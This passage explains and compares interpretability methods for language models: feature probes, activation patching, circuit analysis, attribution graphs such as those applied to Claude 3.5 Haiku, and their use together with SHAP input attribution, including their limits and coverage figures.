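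Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that observing activations and outputs is generally not enough to predict the effect of an edit. For example, two features might always have the same strength in ordinary text. A model that uses only the first would then give the same outputs as a model that uses only the second, so a probe cannot show which feature the model uses. Steering the first feature alone would change the output of the first model but not the second.

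Guo and colleagues also compared two ways of predicting the effect of ablating a feature, using four pairs of language models and autoencoders. In cases where the ablation had an effect, predictions from the language model's own gradients had the correct sign 91% to 97% of the time, compared with only 17% to 35% for predictions from probes. But they fitted each probe to a small group of similar prompts, at most eleven in the evaluation data. The probes also read only the last token, so they predict no change if the feature is active only earlier in the prompt. The result strongly favours gradients for predicting the effects of small edits, but a probe trained on thousands of varied prompts might do better.

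### Activation patching

Activation patching tests a language model's internal parts directly. Researchers run the model on two prompts, copy the activations of some parts from one run into the other, and let the model continue. The effect of a set of parts S is

M(original run) − M(run with the activations of S replaced)

where M is a measure of the output, such as how strongly the model prefers one answer to another.

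In the earlier example, "When Mary and John went out, John gave the keys to" should end with "Mary". If "John gave" is changed to "Mary gave", the answer should be "John". He and colleagues copied the outputs of chosen attention heads from one run to the other and checked whether the answer switched. They tried all 16,384 combinations that can be made from 14 heads in GPT-2 Small, each on 2,048 pairs of prompts. No single head or pair of heads switched the answer in more than 90% of cases, but one set of three did.

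They later tested seven larger chat models with up to 7.6 billion parameters. Three models from one family named countries' capitals with at least 99.9% accuracy. The model with 1.5 billion parameters needed exactly two heads to carry the answer, while those with 0.5 billion and 3 billion needed exactly three. These conclusions can require many runs, because simply testing candidates on 100 prompts would wrongly confirm a claim 38% of the time if a set's true success rate were half a percentage point below the required level.

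Patching shares some of SHAP's difficulties. Researchers have to choose what replaces an activation, such as its value on another prompt, an average value or zero, just as SHAP users have to choose what replaces a withheld input. Replacing one part of the model at a time can also miss parts that compensate for each other, just as leave-one-out misses two sentences when either alone is enough to produce the output.

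A circuit is a set of connected parts of a model that produces a behaviour. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that a circuit typically explains 60% to 80% of the variation in a behaviour, but they do not break this figure down by model or method. There may also be more than one circuit for the same behaviour. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes small networks in which several circuits reproduced the behaviour perfectly and several algorithms matched the same internal computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that switching between common and rare words produced structurally different circuits for the same computation.

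### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph traces how features inside a model lead to one output token. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how they build these graphs at Anthropic:

1. They train features to imitate the model's MLPs, the parts of each layer that process each token separately.
2. For a chosen prompt, they keep the attention patterns fixed and add error terms, so that the resulting replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original.
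3. They draw an arrow between two features, with a value equal to the first feature's strength multiplied by the weight connecting it to the second.
4. They remove the least influential features and arrows to make the graph readable.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. The model completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph contained a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, alongside a more direct path from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, the model answered "Sacramento". Shapley values for the prompt could credit "Dallas" and "capital", but not Texas, because that word isn't in the prompt.

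They also gave the model a short medical case. A woman who was 30 weeks pregnant had severe pain in her upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, a blood pressure of 162/98 and slightly raised liver enzymes. When asked which other symptom to check for, the model suggested visual disturbances. The graph contained features for preeclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy that the prompt did not name. Pregnancy contributed most to these features, followed by blood pressure. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model suggested asking about decreased appetite instead, which fits a gallbladder problem. This is good evidence that these features affected the answer, but Lindsey and colleagues stress that it was a single textbook case.

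These examples were selected successes. The graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts that Lindsey and colleagues tried, and even then showed only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Ameisen and colleagues measured coverage in more detail on a smaller 18-layer model. Without error terms, the replacement model chose the same next token as the original for only 50% of test prompts. In one representative graph, 80% of the direct influence came from features and prompt tokens rather than error terms, but only 61% of the influence along complete paths from prompt to output avoided error terms.

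The error terms make the outputs match exactly, but the replacement model may still reach them differently from the original. Ameisen and colleagues therefore ablated features in the original model and compared the effects on later features with the influence shown in the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72, far higher than the correlations in the SHAP study, although the figures are not directly comparable because the SHAP study measured effects on the output rather than on other features. Predictions of an edit's effects were reasonably accurate one layer later, but the errors grew over subsequent layers.

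Fixing the attention patterns also leaves out how the model computes them. For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed that the model copied the letter B from the correct option, but not how it selected 1945 as the right year. Graphs also normally omit inactive features, even if the model gave its answer because something switched a feature off.

Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and other organisations have since replicated and extended the method, and their work is presented on Neuronpedia, a platform for studying features. *ADAG* (2026) describes a version that uses the model's own MLP neurons and leaves its normal computation intact, so it needs no trained replacement features. But Barez and colleagues note that most current methods explain one token at a time and do not work well on behaviour that develops over a long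 response.

Madsen and colleagues instead build the concepts into the model. In Steerling-8B, the score for each possible next token is an exact sum of contributions from labelled concepts and a remainder, so researchers don't need a probe to estimate how the concepts affect the output. The sum explains the final step, but not how the earlier layers computed which concepts were present.

### Using the methods together

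SHAP and related methods can help researchers decide where to look inside a model. Graphs and patching take a lot of computation and expert time, so it makes sense to first find out which sentences affect an answer. Barez and colleagues similarly recommend input attribution for auditing and debugging, and internal methods when someone needs to know how the model produced a behaviour.

In the two referral models, for instance, Shapley values would highlight both sentences. Suppressing the lung cancer features would then show which model relies on a shared representation.

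Changing the prompt can also test an internal explanation. If the graph for the pregnant patient is right, deleting the statement that she is pregnant should weaken the preeclampsia features and make the model less likely to ask about visual disturbances. If the features weaken but the answer stays the same, the model probably has another route to that answer that the graph missed.

Researchers can also apply Shapley's formula to a language model's internal parts. The results from He and colleagues for all 16,384 combinations of heads would be enough to calculate an exact Shapley value for each of the 14 heads. These values would show each head's average contribution, including for heads outside the smallest sufficient set, but they wouldn't show which heads pass information to which others.

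All the internal methods require access to the model's activations, so a hospital that uses a closed commercial model would need the company's help to apply them.
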